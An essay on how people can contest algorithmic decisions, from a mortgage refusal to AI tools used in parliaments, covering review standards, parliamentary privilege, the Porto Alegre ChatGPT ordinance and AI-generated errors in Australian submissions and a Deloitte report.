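# Contesting algorithmic decisions: redress bodies, expert panels, and binding and advisory rulings

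## What it takes to challenge an algorithm's output

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an algorithm's output and have it reviewed by someone who can change it. Courts and public agencies have long let people appeal against their decisions. Contestability matters for algorithms because software now makes many decisions, or prepares them for a human to sign, including who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit, and which posts stay online. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to contest certain decisions that software makes on its own. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have since been working out what people need in order to use such a right. Legislatures have been slower to address this. Some use AI to summarise evidence or sort letters from the public, but few have a procedure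 for challenging the result.

A mortgage refusal is a good first example because little about it is in doubt. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe Aisha, a first-time buyer whom a bank's automated system turns down because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio is wrong, whether because a clerk made a mistake, the data is out of date, or the bank's formula is faulty. Suppose for now that a clerk entered an income well below what Aisha earns.

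### The parts of a mechanism

Aisha first needs notice that the bank refused her, that software made the decision, and that she may object. She needs access to the evidence, here the income figure in her file. She also needs standing, the right to bring a challenge, which she has because the decision was about her. Her grounds must be ones the procedure accepts. A complaint that the figure is wrong will nearly always qualify, but a complaint that the bank worries too much about debt may not. She then needs a reviewer to hear her challenge and a standard of proof for that reviewer to apply. If she wins, there has to be a remedy, such as running the software again with the right income. The ruling also needs some force, or the bank can leave the refusal in place.

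Somebody has to settle most of the terms of a challenge before the first complaint arrives. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, list the choices: what people may contest, who may contest it, who answers for the decision, and what type of review follows. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes their procedure as having two separate notices, one of the decision and one of the possibility of contesting it. Separating them is sensible because a person can know that a bank refused her without knowing that she could object.

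The type of review can affect whether a challenge succeeds. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) borrows a distinction from administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. A merits review examines the facts, law and policy to determine whether the decision was the right one, while a judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful. A reviewer who could consider only the process might find that the bank had followed its procedure and leave Aisha's false income uncorrected. Software can also narrow the grounds for a challenge. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* warns against letting an automated system's criteria replace the legal ones. If the law grants a disability benefit for "medical necessity", the factors in the software shouldn't become the only way to show it.

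A mechanism for contesting decisions can fail at any of its parts. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) identifies five types of failure: the person doesn't know why the decision went against her; she has an explanation but can't check it; she has evidence but nowhere to take it; the forum has no criteria for a successful challenge; or she wins but nobody corrects the record. Stewart argues that most research and regulation has tried to fix the first.

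Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, from 19 countries and the years 2012 to 2025. Of those that had ended, challengers with some access to the evidence won 101 out of 109, and challengers with none won 1 out of 11. This large gap is only weak evidence that access helps challengers win. Stewart says that selection almost certainly explains much of it, one person did all the coding, and eleven cases is very few. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded "partial" access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim and "none" if they couldn't, and plaintiffs with a specific claim were probably more likely to win anyway.

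Six cases against online platforms were exceptions in the data. The challengers had full access to the evidence but lost because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. A challenger with access to the evidence still needs legal grounds, and the law may not provide any.

### Contesting a decision or working around it

The bank might also try to help Aisha by telling her that she would qualify if she paid off her car loan. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse, and they have studied it far more than contestability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the two as counterparts. Both aim at an approved loan. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct, so the applicant has to change her situation and become someone who would repay. Contestability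 starts from the presumption that the refusal may be wrong because she would have repaid all along, in which case the bank has to change its decision.

The difference affects Aisha financially because, if she takes the advice, she will pay off a debt to satisfy a ratio that was never hers.

Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns a future decision and contestability a past one, and that a bank has less reason to support the second. Telling applicants how to qualify does it little harm, but helping them find its mistakes may reduce trust in it or expose it to liability. Recourse and contestability also require different information. Recourse needs facts that a person can change, such as how many internships she has done, while a complaint of discrimination usually depends on facts she can't change, such as race or age. A bank or employer that sends out one standard explanation will therefore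 tend to support recourse but not contestability.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

To work out what would show that the refusal was wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues first separate three versions of the decision. Let $y$ equal 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The *normatively correct* decision is $y$, which nobody can observe when the decision is made. The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve her if $p(x)$, the probability of repayment given her true features $x$, is above a threshold $\tau$, which the lender sets according to how much risk it accepts. The *actual* decision is to approve her if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\hat{p}$ is the lender's estimate of that probability and $\tilde{x}$ are the features in its files.

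An algorithm's output can be wrong because of errors in the case file, errors in the model, or facts that the model's features leave out, and showing each requires a different kind of evidence.

Aisha is disputing the income recorded in her file, so she has to prove her true income and show that the correct figure would have reversed the result. If she would have failed anyway, the mistake was harmless. To help her show that the result would have changed, the paper proposes "what-if" access, the chance to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. It would be awkward for a bank to reject such a result, because it would have to cast doubt on the model it relies on.

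Evidence against a model's decision comes from other models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so a lender could have ended up with any of many models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. At least 30 of the models are wrong, because 70 are wrong if she should be approved and 30 are wrong if she should be refused. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model, the chance that it picked a wrong one is therefore at least 30 percent. In general, this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares. It can't exceed one half, so the bound alone can't establish that a refusal was more likely wrong than right.

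The third kind of evidence is a fact that the model never received as an input. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts, her handwritten notes and the version history of the file. The software may have made the best possible use of its inputs and still be wrong about her. The researchers prove that additional evidence never increases the average number of mistakes in ideal predictions, and may reduce it. They concede that this result is hard to apply, since a school has no model of how a notebook changes the probability that a student cheated. In practice, the two sides will have to argue about how much such evidence should count.

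Ordinary explanations of AI decisions do worse than any of these. A common type is the counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". The paper proves that when such a statement conflicts with a sound intuition about who deserves a loan, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, and most models err somewhere. Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about Aisha with a shorter argument. The right counterfactual would expose the wrong ratio, but many counterfactuals are true and nothing guarantees that she receives that one. It would be easier to show her the record and ask if it is correct.

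### Enough to start a review, enough to reverse

The two papers treat discrimination differently. Huang and Grote think that a sentence such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be grounds for a challenge, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical complaints aside and hold the decision maker to its own standards. The papers also require different amounts of proof. Huang and Grote distinguish a trigger standard, which is enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which is enough to reverse the decision. Their account uses the lower standard, a "serious possibility of error", while Freiesleben and colleagues seek grounds for reversal.

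Much of the evidence so far looks stronger if a review requires less evidence than a reversal. If thirty out of a hundred models give a different result, that is a strong reason to review the output but a doubtful reason to reverse it automatically. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model puts Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern behind the prediction is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, he has to argue that he is among the 5 percent of cases it gets wrong. His diagnosis ought to be enough to get a review, in which a doctor would decide whether to reverse the prediction.

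There is some disagreement about who should carry the burden. Huang and Grote say that contestability requires the person affected to detect the error, and they suggest case workers to help her, because most people don't know which questions to put to a model. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden on the operator, who should have to demonstrate that the decision was fair. A procedure can divide the burden by using two standards. The challenger first shows a serious possibility of error, and then the operator, who has the data and the model, has to defend the output. That seems more workable, provided that someone who can't see inside the system can meet the first standard.

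### An individual right, and the faults that it can miss

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that recent US proposals concentrated on governing whole systems in advance, through measures such as impact assessments and audits. They argue for an individual right to contest as well, modelled on due process, the American constitutional tradition of fair procedure. Aisha's case supports their argument. An audit can establish that a lender's model is accurate across 100,000 applicants and still miss that the income it has for Aisha is wrong, because she is the person who knows the correct figure.

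They sort the possible designs along two axes. A contestation *rule* spells out the details in advance, such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a contestation *standard* says only that people may contest and leaves the procedure to later decision makers. A *procedural* design provides a process. A *substantive* one also fixes the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. Applied to the mortgage, the four combinations might look like this:

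| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The bank must answer an objection within, say, 30 days. | The same deadline applies, and a refusal that rests on a wrong income figure must fall. |
| Standard | Aisha may contest the refusal; the bank or a court works out how. | Aisha may contest a refusal that rests on wrong data; the bank or a court works out how. |

The GDPR's right to contest sets no deadlines or form of complaint, so by these definitions it seems to be a standard. Standards can fit cases that no legislator foresaw. They also let the operator design the procedure for challenging its own decisions, which is a serious drawback if Huang and Grote are right about the bank's incentives.

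The main objection to an individual right is that it corrects individual cases without fixing the system. If Aisha's ratio was wrong because a clerk slipped, her appeal repairs all the damage. If the formula is faulty, the bank has miscalculated for every applicant, and her appeal may fix one mortgage while the formula keeps producing refusals. People who lack the time or knowledge to appeal get nothing. Courts don't readily fill the gap because, as a contribution on Verfassungsblog points out, their remedies generally concern the impact of decisions on specific individuals, not on groups. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) predicts that court appeals against decisions made at scale would overwhelm an already pressured system.

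One answer is to let people complain together. Some of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed called for class actions, on the grounds that an AI system is more likely to affect people as members of a group, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest. Another answer, which Abiri (2026) proposes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is for remedies to correct the rules as well as the outcome. Kaminski and Urban propose the individual right as an addition to systemic regulation, so the objection applies mainly to relying on appeals alone.

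### How much force a ruling has

How far an appeal reaches depends on what the reviewer can order. Suppose that Aisha's case did turn on the formula, and that the reviewer agrees with her. From weakest to strongest, the ruling might be:

1. Advice. The bank may decline to follow it.
2. Comply or explain. The bank follows the ruling or publishes its reasons for refusing.
3. Binding in one case. The bank must recalculate Aisha's ratio, and may keep the formula.
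4. Binding with general effect. The bank must correct the formula, and perhaps reopen earlier refusals.
5. Suspension. The bank must stop using the system until someone has repaired it.

This ordering mixes how binding a ruling is with how many cases it affects. If the bank cares about its reputation, published advice about the formula could help more applicants than a binding ruling on one mortgage. Suspending the system also harms people it was serving correctly, so a reviewer might reasonably ask for stronger proof before suspending it than before correcting one file.

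### Why a legislature is a harder case

Suppose a parliamentary committee uses an AI tool to sort several thousand public submissions on a housing bill. The tool files most of the letters from tenants under "general comments", where few members look. The committee then reports, and the chamber votes on the bill.

Nobody here is in Aisha's position. The tenants who wrote have lost a reader for their submissions. Tenants who never wrote may also have lost something if the law turns out worse for them, but none of them can point to a decision about them personally. A standing rule that requires a personal loss might leave no one able to bring a challenge, while a looser rule might allow every resident of the country to bring one. Even people with an obvious injury struggle to get a hearing. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) cites research by Metcalf and colleagues on US civil courts, where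 people who sue over algorithmic harm may lack the documents and recognised expertise, and have trouble convincing a court to hear them.

The measure of error is also less clear. In the definitions above, $y$ has a meaning because a loan is either repaid or not. Some legislative outputs also have a right answer, such as a quoted figure. But no later event shows whether 4,000 letters were ordered fairly, so a reviewer would have to judge the ordering against criteria that the legislature had written down beforehand.

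The vote also complicates a challenge. Huang and Grote confine their account to fully automated decisions because, once a human has the final say, a challenger also has to understand what that person did with the output. People can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one. In a chamber, several hundred people do this at once, and most of them don't explain each influence on their vote. The bank can rerun Aisha's application with the right income and see if the answer changes. The committee can rerun the sorting tool, but nobody can test whether the tenants' letters would have changed the members' votes, and each member may say in good faith that the letters would have made no difference.

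Challenges would therefore almost never succeed if they required proof that the output changed a vote. It seems better to ask only whether the output was wrong, and to ask early. If a correction arrives before the vote, the committee has to reread some of the file, but if it arrives a week after, members can change the law only by legislating again.

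## Challenging AI outputs in parliaments today

Parliaments have adopted AI faster than they have written rules for it. In May 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which has 183 national parliaments as members, put the share using AI at about 88 percent. This preliminary figure appears in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the IPU's summary of a meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, describes the finished survey, which covered 118 parliamentary chambers in 89 countries. "Using AI" could presumably mean anything from subtitling every sitting to a few clerks trying a chatbot, so the percentage doesn't show how much members rely on the output.

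The IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) collects 72 use cases from 12 parliaments and chambers. Bill drafting and amendments account for 21 of them, and transcription and translation for 17. Others cover sorting documents by subject, answering questions from the public, and analysing citizens' opinions on bills. Chile's Chamber of Deputies describes an assistant that determines whether a bill is admissible, which is close to making a decision. A use case describes how a system should work, so inclusion in the collection doesn't prove that a parliament runs the tool.

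### Three tools and a bill

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, has used AI since 2021 to subtitle live broadcasts of its plenary sittings, which now run to about 1,000 hours a year. Albin (2026) explains that the system transcribes the feed while a human supervisor watches the text and corrects it when needed. The IPU calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person monitors a running system instead of approving each output. It suits subtitles well because the supervisor can check the text against the speech, which a deaf viewer who suspects a mistake is less able to do.

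Italy's Chamber of Deputies has described a tool that computes similarity scores for amendments. Software of this kind usually converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar wording or meaning get similar vectors. The score for two amendments $a$ and $b$ is then often

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Staff facing hundreds of amendments can use the scores to group near-duplicates. The trouble is that two amendments may differ by a single "not" and still score close to 1.

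A mistake here could affect what members vote on. Under the Chamber's rules, when many amendments to one text differ only by graduated figures or expressions, the President puts the most distant one and some intermediate ones to the vote and declares the rest absorbed. If staff relied on the scores to assemble such a series, an amendment that didn't belong in it might never get a vote of its own. The member who tabled it would at least be in a position similar to Aisha's with the bank, because she would have a personal interest in the mistake, she could prove it by reading out the two texts, and the President could correct it before the vote.

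The IPU's *Natural-language querying of legislative processes and contents* (2024) describes the Italian Senate's plan for a public search tool. A visitor to the Senate's website types a question such as "What is the current status of the education reform bill?" A language model interprets the question, and the system retrieves the bill's status, milestones and text from the legislative database. If the model can't understand the question, it asks the visitor to reword it. The visitor can open the full text or ask a follow-up question, and the system logs the exchange to improve the model. The plan has no step for a visitor who gets a clear but wrong answer. The Senate intends to measure accuracy and user satisfaction, but visitors who don't know an answer is wrong may be satisfied with it. The link to the full text is a better safeguard because visitors can use it to check the answer.

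Kazakhstan's parliament has gone further and used a platform called AI-Quryltai to help draft a law on children's digital and information security, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan’s Qurultay and IPU discuss digital transformation and parliamentary cooperation*. Deputy Speaker Dinara Zakiyeva explained the platform and the bill's main provisions to colleagues.

People often won't know that AI was used. The officials in Rome reported that much AI use in parliaments is informal, undeclared and ungoverned. Staff and members use personal accounts, and some members buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract the institution has signed. In these cases even the administration may not know there is an output to challenge.

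### What the guidelines offer a challenger

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a UK body that supports democratic institutions abroad, published general guidance on AI for parliaments in July 2024, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) published its own that December. *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024) contains the foundation's 40 guidelines, written by 22 specialists from 16 countries. The specialists want AI decisions that people can understand, trace and justify, with explanations suited to different audiences, including citizens.

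The IPU's guideline on human autonomy and oversight advises parliaments to open a digital channel for user feedback on the outputs of generative AI. It also advises them to set measurable criteria for acceptable and unacceptable system behaviour, produce regular oversight reports, and name a post or body with the authority to withdraw a system that can't meet the criteria. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* adds rules for disclosing AI use in the legislative process. It also calls for outputs that parliaments can explain and experts can validate, and for systems that auditors can examine. Between them, the two organisations' guidelines also propose audits and an ethics oversight body.

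A parliament that did all this would have several parts of a contestation mechanism. Disclosure would give people notice, audits would produce evidence, and the criteria for acceptable behaviour could serve as grounds. However, the only remedy in the guideline on oversight is withdrawing the whole system, not anything smaller, such as reissuing one faulty summary. If a tool that several committees use misreads a tenant's letter, an official is unlikely to shut it down. The IPU also doesn't connect the feedback channel to the person who can withdraw the system. Someone who reports an error has no assurance of a reply, a deadline or reasons.

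Both sets are voluntary, and neither gives anyone a right to a ruling. The Westminster specialists describe theirs as general guidance for parliaments developing their own rules. A right to a ruling would have to come from those rules or from legislation.

Auditors can examine an AI system only while it is still available. One parliament told the Rome meeting that its provider had switched off a model two weeks earlier, and staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. After the switch-off, nobody could have rerun a disputed summary on the old model. A parliament that expects challenges therefore needs to keep the inputs, the outputs and the instructions it gave the model.

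The IPU's later documents add oversight but no right to challenge AI outputs. *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments* (Williamson, 2025) sorts parliaments into six levels, from Level 0, where a few people use AI informally, to Level 5, where a parliament helps to set global standards. Level 3 introduces enforcement mechanisms, internal auditing of algorithms and regular public reports. At Level 4, parliaments should have clear lines of responsibility for every AI decision and outcome. Levels 0 to 4 include no way for a member or citizen to lodge a challenge and receive a decision. The framework's sample metrics include the number of AI applications in operation, staff test scores and stakeholder satisfaction. Williamson doesn't suggest counting reported errors or how many of them staff corrected, though both would be easy to add.

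In April 2026, an IPU committee in Istanbul adopted the motion *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), which calls on member parliaments to carry out an earlier declaration on responsible AI, take part in exchanges between parliaments, engage in international rule-making, and strengthen their own capacity, including through responsible use of AI tools. None of these four requests concerns challenge or redress. The IPU seems aware of the wider gap. Its 2026 survey report, quoted by Rey, states that accountability in parliaments' AI governance "remains largely unaddressed". Rey adds that the report assigns responsibility mostly to staff and doesn't cover whether elected members should answer for how their parliament uses AI.

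### Procedures that already exist

Without a special procedure, people have to use the ones that parliaments built for other purposes. Details differ between countries, but the main routes look roughly like this:

| Challenger | Route | What it can obtain | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Point of order | A ruling that someone broke the house's rules | The presiding officer, in some chambers subject to appeal |
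| Member or official | Correction of the official record | An accurate report of what a speaker said | The record's editors, or the house |
| Member | Amendment | Different wording in the bill | A majority in committee or in the chamber |
| Citizen | Petition | A reply, sometimes a debate | A petitions committee |
| Citizen | Feedback form | Possibly a repair | The team that runs the tool |
| Journalist | Information request | Documents | The administration, then perhaps a regulator or court |
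| Journalist | Publication | Public pressure | Nobody has to act |

**Members and officials.** A point of order looks most like a challenge, since a member objects and the presiding officer rules at once, but it can only enforce the house's existing rules. In the UK House of Commons, Speakers regularly tell members that the accuracy of a minister's statement is not a matter for the Chair, and they would probably answer a complaint about an AI summary the same way. If a house adopted the IPU's advice on disclosure as a standing order, failing to declare an AI draft would break a rule, and a member could raise it as a point of order. Existing rules do cover one AI risk that officials discussed in Rome. A productivity tool with access to unpublished committee papers may work them into a text that someone circulates, and many parliaments treat such a leak as a breach whether or not software caused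 it.

Reporters correct the official record only where it misreports what was said. If speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the member can ask the reporters to fix it, and the recording will show which is right. If the member said "fifty" because an AI briefing had the wrong figure, the record is accurate and the reporters should not change it. The House of Commons has a formal process for members to correct what they said, but the member has to choose to use it. An opponent can point out the error in debate but can't compel a correction. False citations in written evidence raise the same difficulty, because a committee can publish a submission exactly as it was received even if its contents are false.

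A member who thinks a drafting tool has produced a bad clause can propose an amendment without having to prove how the clause came about. This is the most powerful route in the table because it changes the law itself, but the majority decides whether it succeeds. A vote is also a poor way to find out whether, for example, a summary left out 900 letters. A member of a small party may be right about the letters and still lose.

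Officials can usually do more than members at an early stage, when a clerk can correct a summary before anyone outside the office sees it. Much depends on whether someone has been assigned to do this. The Rome summary lists functions that parliaments need to assign explicitly, including deciding on AI strategy and owning each tool, and warns that functions without a named owner "fall through the cracks".

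Petitions can help the tenants whose letters the committee's tool misfiled because petitioners don't usually have to show a personal loss. Germany's constitution gives everyone the right to petition parliament, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1953 that the recipient must examine a petition and tell the petitioner how it dealt with it. This entitles the petitioner to an answer but not to a ruling on whether the tool made a mistake, and the answer may come long after the vote. British e-petitions are less suitable because they need 10,000 signatures for a government response and 100,000 for the Petitions Committee to consider a debate, and few people will gather 10,000 signatures about the sorting of letters.

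A feedback form is a quick way to report a wrong answer from a search tool, and it may be all a citizen needs. But the team behind the tool decides what to do with the report, which is fine for a broken link but less appropriate for a complaint that the tool favours one side of a debate.

Journalists can use freedom of information requests to get evidence that the other routes lack, and they generally don't need a stake in the matter. But legislatures have often protected themselves from such requests. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. The British Act covers both Houses of Parliament but exempts information when this is needed to protect parliamentary privilege, and the Speaker can settle that question for the Commons by signing a certificate.

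Public access to a document can depend more on who holds it than on what it contains. In 2015 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that the Bundestag had to release papers by its research service, reasoning that the service does administrative work even when members use the results in their parliamentary work. That reasoning might well cover an AI-written briefing from the same service, but probably not a member's own chats with a chatbot. The British position is similar. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT queries by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, from his department. Individual members of parliament aren't public authorities under the Act, so the same request to a backbencher would have failed.

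Journalists who have the evidence can publish it, and a parliament that cares about its reputation may then act. No one has to respond, though, and a funny error makes a better story than a dull one, even when the funny error is in an unimportant speech and the dull one is in an important summary.

### Why courts seldom help

Parliamentary privilege is the main obstacle to suing when these routes fail. This legal protection lets a legislature conduct its business without outside interference. In England it rests partly on the Bill of Rights of 1689, which bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

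*Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974) shows how strong the protection is. Pickin claimed that the railway board had misled Parliament to obtain a private Act that affected his rights to land. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an Act on the parliamentary roll was law and refused to investigate how its promoters had obtained it. Since an allegation of deceit was not enough to make the court investigate, a misleading AI summary is very unlikely to be enough.

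American federal courts reach a similar result through the enrolled bill rule. An enrolled bill is the final copy that the presiding officers of both houses sign before it goes to the president. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers argued that a tariff law was invalid because the enrolled copy lacked a section that Congress had passed. The Supreme Court treated the officers' signatures as conclusive and declined to compare the copy with the legislative journals.

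The rule applies even when everyone can see the mistake. While Congress was passing the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, a clerk changed a limit on Medicare payments for rented medical equipment from 13 months to 36. The Senate had voted on 13, the House voted on 36, and the president signed the version with 13. The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the Act, but a federal appeals court relied on *Marshall Field* and rejected the claim in 2007. Courts would presumably respond the same way if a drafting tool altered a number between the two chambers. Some US states let courts check the journals, which gives challengers there slightly better prospects. But the journals would show only that the texts differed, not that a bad summary had persuaded someone to vote for one of them.

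Courts have reasons for this restraint. Members relied on bad information long before AI, so if judges could reopen a law on that ground, they would face many challenges. People also need to know which laws are in force. These are good arguments against striking down an Act years later, but much weaker ones against letting somebody check a summary before the vote.

A German case from July 2023 shows that a court can sometimes act before a parliament votes. Thomas Heilmann, a Christian Democrat member of the Bundestag, complained that he had too little time to study a heavily amended bill on heating systems. The Federal Constitutional Court issued an interim order barring the Bundestag from holding the final readings that week. Heilmann was defending his own right as a member to take part in the deliberation, a claim that the tenants couldn't have made. It would also be hard to argue that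 one faulty AI summary impairs a member's rights as seriously as a rushed timetable.

Data protection law offers another limited way to challenge an AI output. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR could apply to an Austrian parliamentary committee of inquiry, after a witness complained that the committee had published his name. Someone whom an AI summary confuses with another person might therefore be able to complain to a data protection authority. The tenants would struggle to do so, because filing a letter under the wrong heading isn't obviously an error in their personal data.

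The EU AI Act's effect on legislators is uncertain. Its stricter duties apply to listed high-risk uses, including tools that help judges interpret the law and tools meant to influence how people vote in elections and referendums. The list doesn't include drafting bills, summarising evidence or advising members on a vote in the chamber. A parliament, or even a member who uses a chatbot for work, may still count as a "deployer", the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. It is unclear how far a national regulator could then investigate without breaching parliamentary privilege.

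Under a separate duty, deployers must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A parliament whose staff check its AI-generated summaries would normally qualify for that exception, so readers might never learn that AI wrote the first draft.

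### Porto Alegre's undisclosed draft

The best-known AI-written law is a 2023 ordinance from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, and it involved no visible error. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, wanted to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt, and it returned a full draft within seconds. By his account, the draft included ideas he hadn't asked for, such as a deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter. He submitted it without telling his colleagues where it came from. All 36 council members approved the ordinance in October, and it took effect on 23 November. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role days later.

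He told the Associated Press that the proposal wouldn't even have reached a vote if he had disclosed AI's role earlier. He argued that it would be unfair for residents to lose a useful measure merely because AI had written it. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the episode a dangerous precedent but later concluded that AI drafting would become a trend, "unfortunately or fortunately".

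Rosário has a point, because the councillors had the full text and each could have objected to any clause. Legislators regularly vote on bills that lobbyists, ministries or assistants drafted, often without asking who wrote them. If the ordinance is good, its origin does not leave the people of Porto Alegre worse off.

His argument is weaker for the provisions he hadn't thought of himself. Colleagues who read a deadline in a councillor's bill tend to assume that he chose it for a reason and perhaps checked that the water department could meet it. If they had known that a chatbot added the deadline, somebody might have asked about it. Disclosure would also have let them compare the prompt with the draft and see which parts were Rosário's policy. By the time he told them, the ordinance was in force, and a court could have overturned it only for a defect other than his failure to disclose the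 chatbot's role.

Disclosing that AI helped write a draft exposes it to prejudice, though this may lessen as such drafts become common. Kazakhstan's parliament openly presented its AI-assisted bill as an achievement. Its case is hard to compare with Rosário's because the leadership there was promoting the technology, whereas he was one councillor who expected his colleagues to object.

### Rules for members in Germany

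To prevent another Porto Alegre, parliaments have to regulate their own members, which is harder than regulating their staff. Germany's 2026 debate over rules for politicians' use of AI faces this problem. The Bundestag's administration can assign a supervisor to its subtitling system, but it has no comparable authority over how a member prepares a speech, because Article 38 of the constitution makes members subject only to their conscience and not bound by orders or instructions.

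A ban on using AI would be hard to reconcile with that freedom. A duty to disclose its use seems easier to defend, because the Bundestag already requires members to disclose outside income. Members challenged the income rules before the Federal Constitutional Court, which let them stand in 2007 after its eight judges split four to four. The Bundestag's Presidium, made up of its president and vice-presidents, can fine members who break the rules. A rule on AI could follow the same model, but it would probably be challenged too, since four judges had doubts about income disclosure.

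The drafters of a disclosure rule would have to decide which uses of AI members must declare. If members must declare AI use whether a chatbot shortened a paragraph or wrote a bill, nearly every document will soon carry the same label, and readers will ignore it. It would be more useful to limit the duty to texts that others rely on, such as bills, amendments and committee reports, and to ask for the prompt when the model generated provisions that the member had not specified.

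A rule requiring members to declare AI drafts would be hard to enforce. Payments leave bank records, but a paragraph from a chatbot looks much like any other, and software that claims to detect AI writing makes mistakes. The Presidium would mostly depend on admissions and leaks. It could fine a member caught breaking the rule, but correcting any error in the bill would still require an amendment.

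## Errors in AI-written evidence and AI-sorted public submissions

Rules for members wouldn't cover AI-written text that outsiders send to a parliament. In 2023, four accounting academics called for tighter regulation of the big consulting firms in a submission to an Australian parliamentary joint committee examining the firms' ethics. One of them, James Guthrie of Macquarie University, had used Google's chatbot Bard for research, and it invented several accusations, Information Age reported. The submission included a claim that KPMG had audited the Commonwealth Bank during a scandal there, but KPMG says it has never audited the bank. It also included a false claim about Deloitte and the builder Probuild, according to Cyber Daily's *Researchers apologise to big 4 consultancy firms for false AI-based accusations* (2023).

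The committee published the submission without noticing the error. Senator Richard Colbeck later told a Senate hearing that it was discovered only when the accused party objected, and that committee staff have little capacity to check for such errors. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* also quotes Richard Pye, the Clerk of the Senate, as saying that the contents had "seemed plausible". That is understandable, since the writers were academics discussing their own field.

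Parliamentary privilege protects a submission to a committee, so the firms couldn't sue for defamation. They had to ask the parliament for help, and Deloitte's lawyer requested a correction. An Australian committee can withhold a submission, remove parts of it or publish a reply beside it. According to a letter published by the NSW Parliament, the committee in a parallel Senate inquiry into consulting let someone criticised in another submission respond, and put the response on its website.

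The academics couldn't simply withdraw their text either, because a submission belongs to the committee once received. Guthrie apologised in a letter to the Senate. The false sections were taken down, and the parliament expected a new document to replace them, according to HRD's *Group of academics uses Google Bard tool for submission to parliamentary inquiry*. Because the academics admitted the mistake, the committee didn't have to decide whom to believe. If they had stood by their claims, the firms might have got no more than a published reply.

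Pye hoped that software might one day flag AI-generated passages in submissions. He also warned against automatically dismissing them, because AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to write to parliament. Checking a submission's claims seems more useful than checking whether AI wrote it, because a false accusation does the same damage when a person invents it without AI.

### Deloitte's invented references

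Deloitte, a victim of errors in AI-written evidence in 2023, was responsible for such errors itself in 2025. Australia's employment department had hired the firm to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The department published the report on 14 August 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, alerted the press to references in it that looked invented.

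On 22 August a journalist emailed the department evidence that the report had attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The department later released the email under freedom of information law (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list and didn't affect the report's substance. According to a further release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte corrected six footnotes that had cited one of the imaginary books by citing the same chapter of a real book in all six. The chapter's existence is poor evidence that anyone had relied on it when writing the report. Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* later reported new citation errors in the corrected version, and two academics questioned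 whether their work was relevant to the passages that cited it.

The journalist found a more serious error on 27 August. The report quoted a judge in a 2019 case about welfare debts, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The quotation was in the report's summary of the case, so the errors extended beyond the references.

Deloitte explained in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025) that staff had used chatbots to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. People had then reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

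The department had checked some of the references before publication, but mainly for formatting. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in eleven footnotes, most of them broken only by a stray space in the address. After the journalist's query, the department went through the references one by one and marked each as accurate or in need of review. Officials could have done this tedious but simple check in July.

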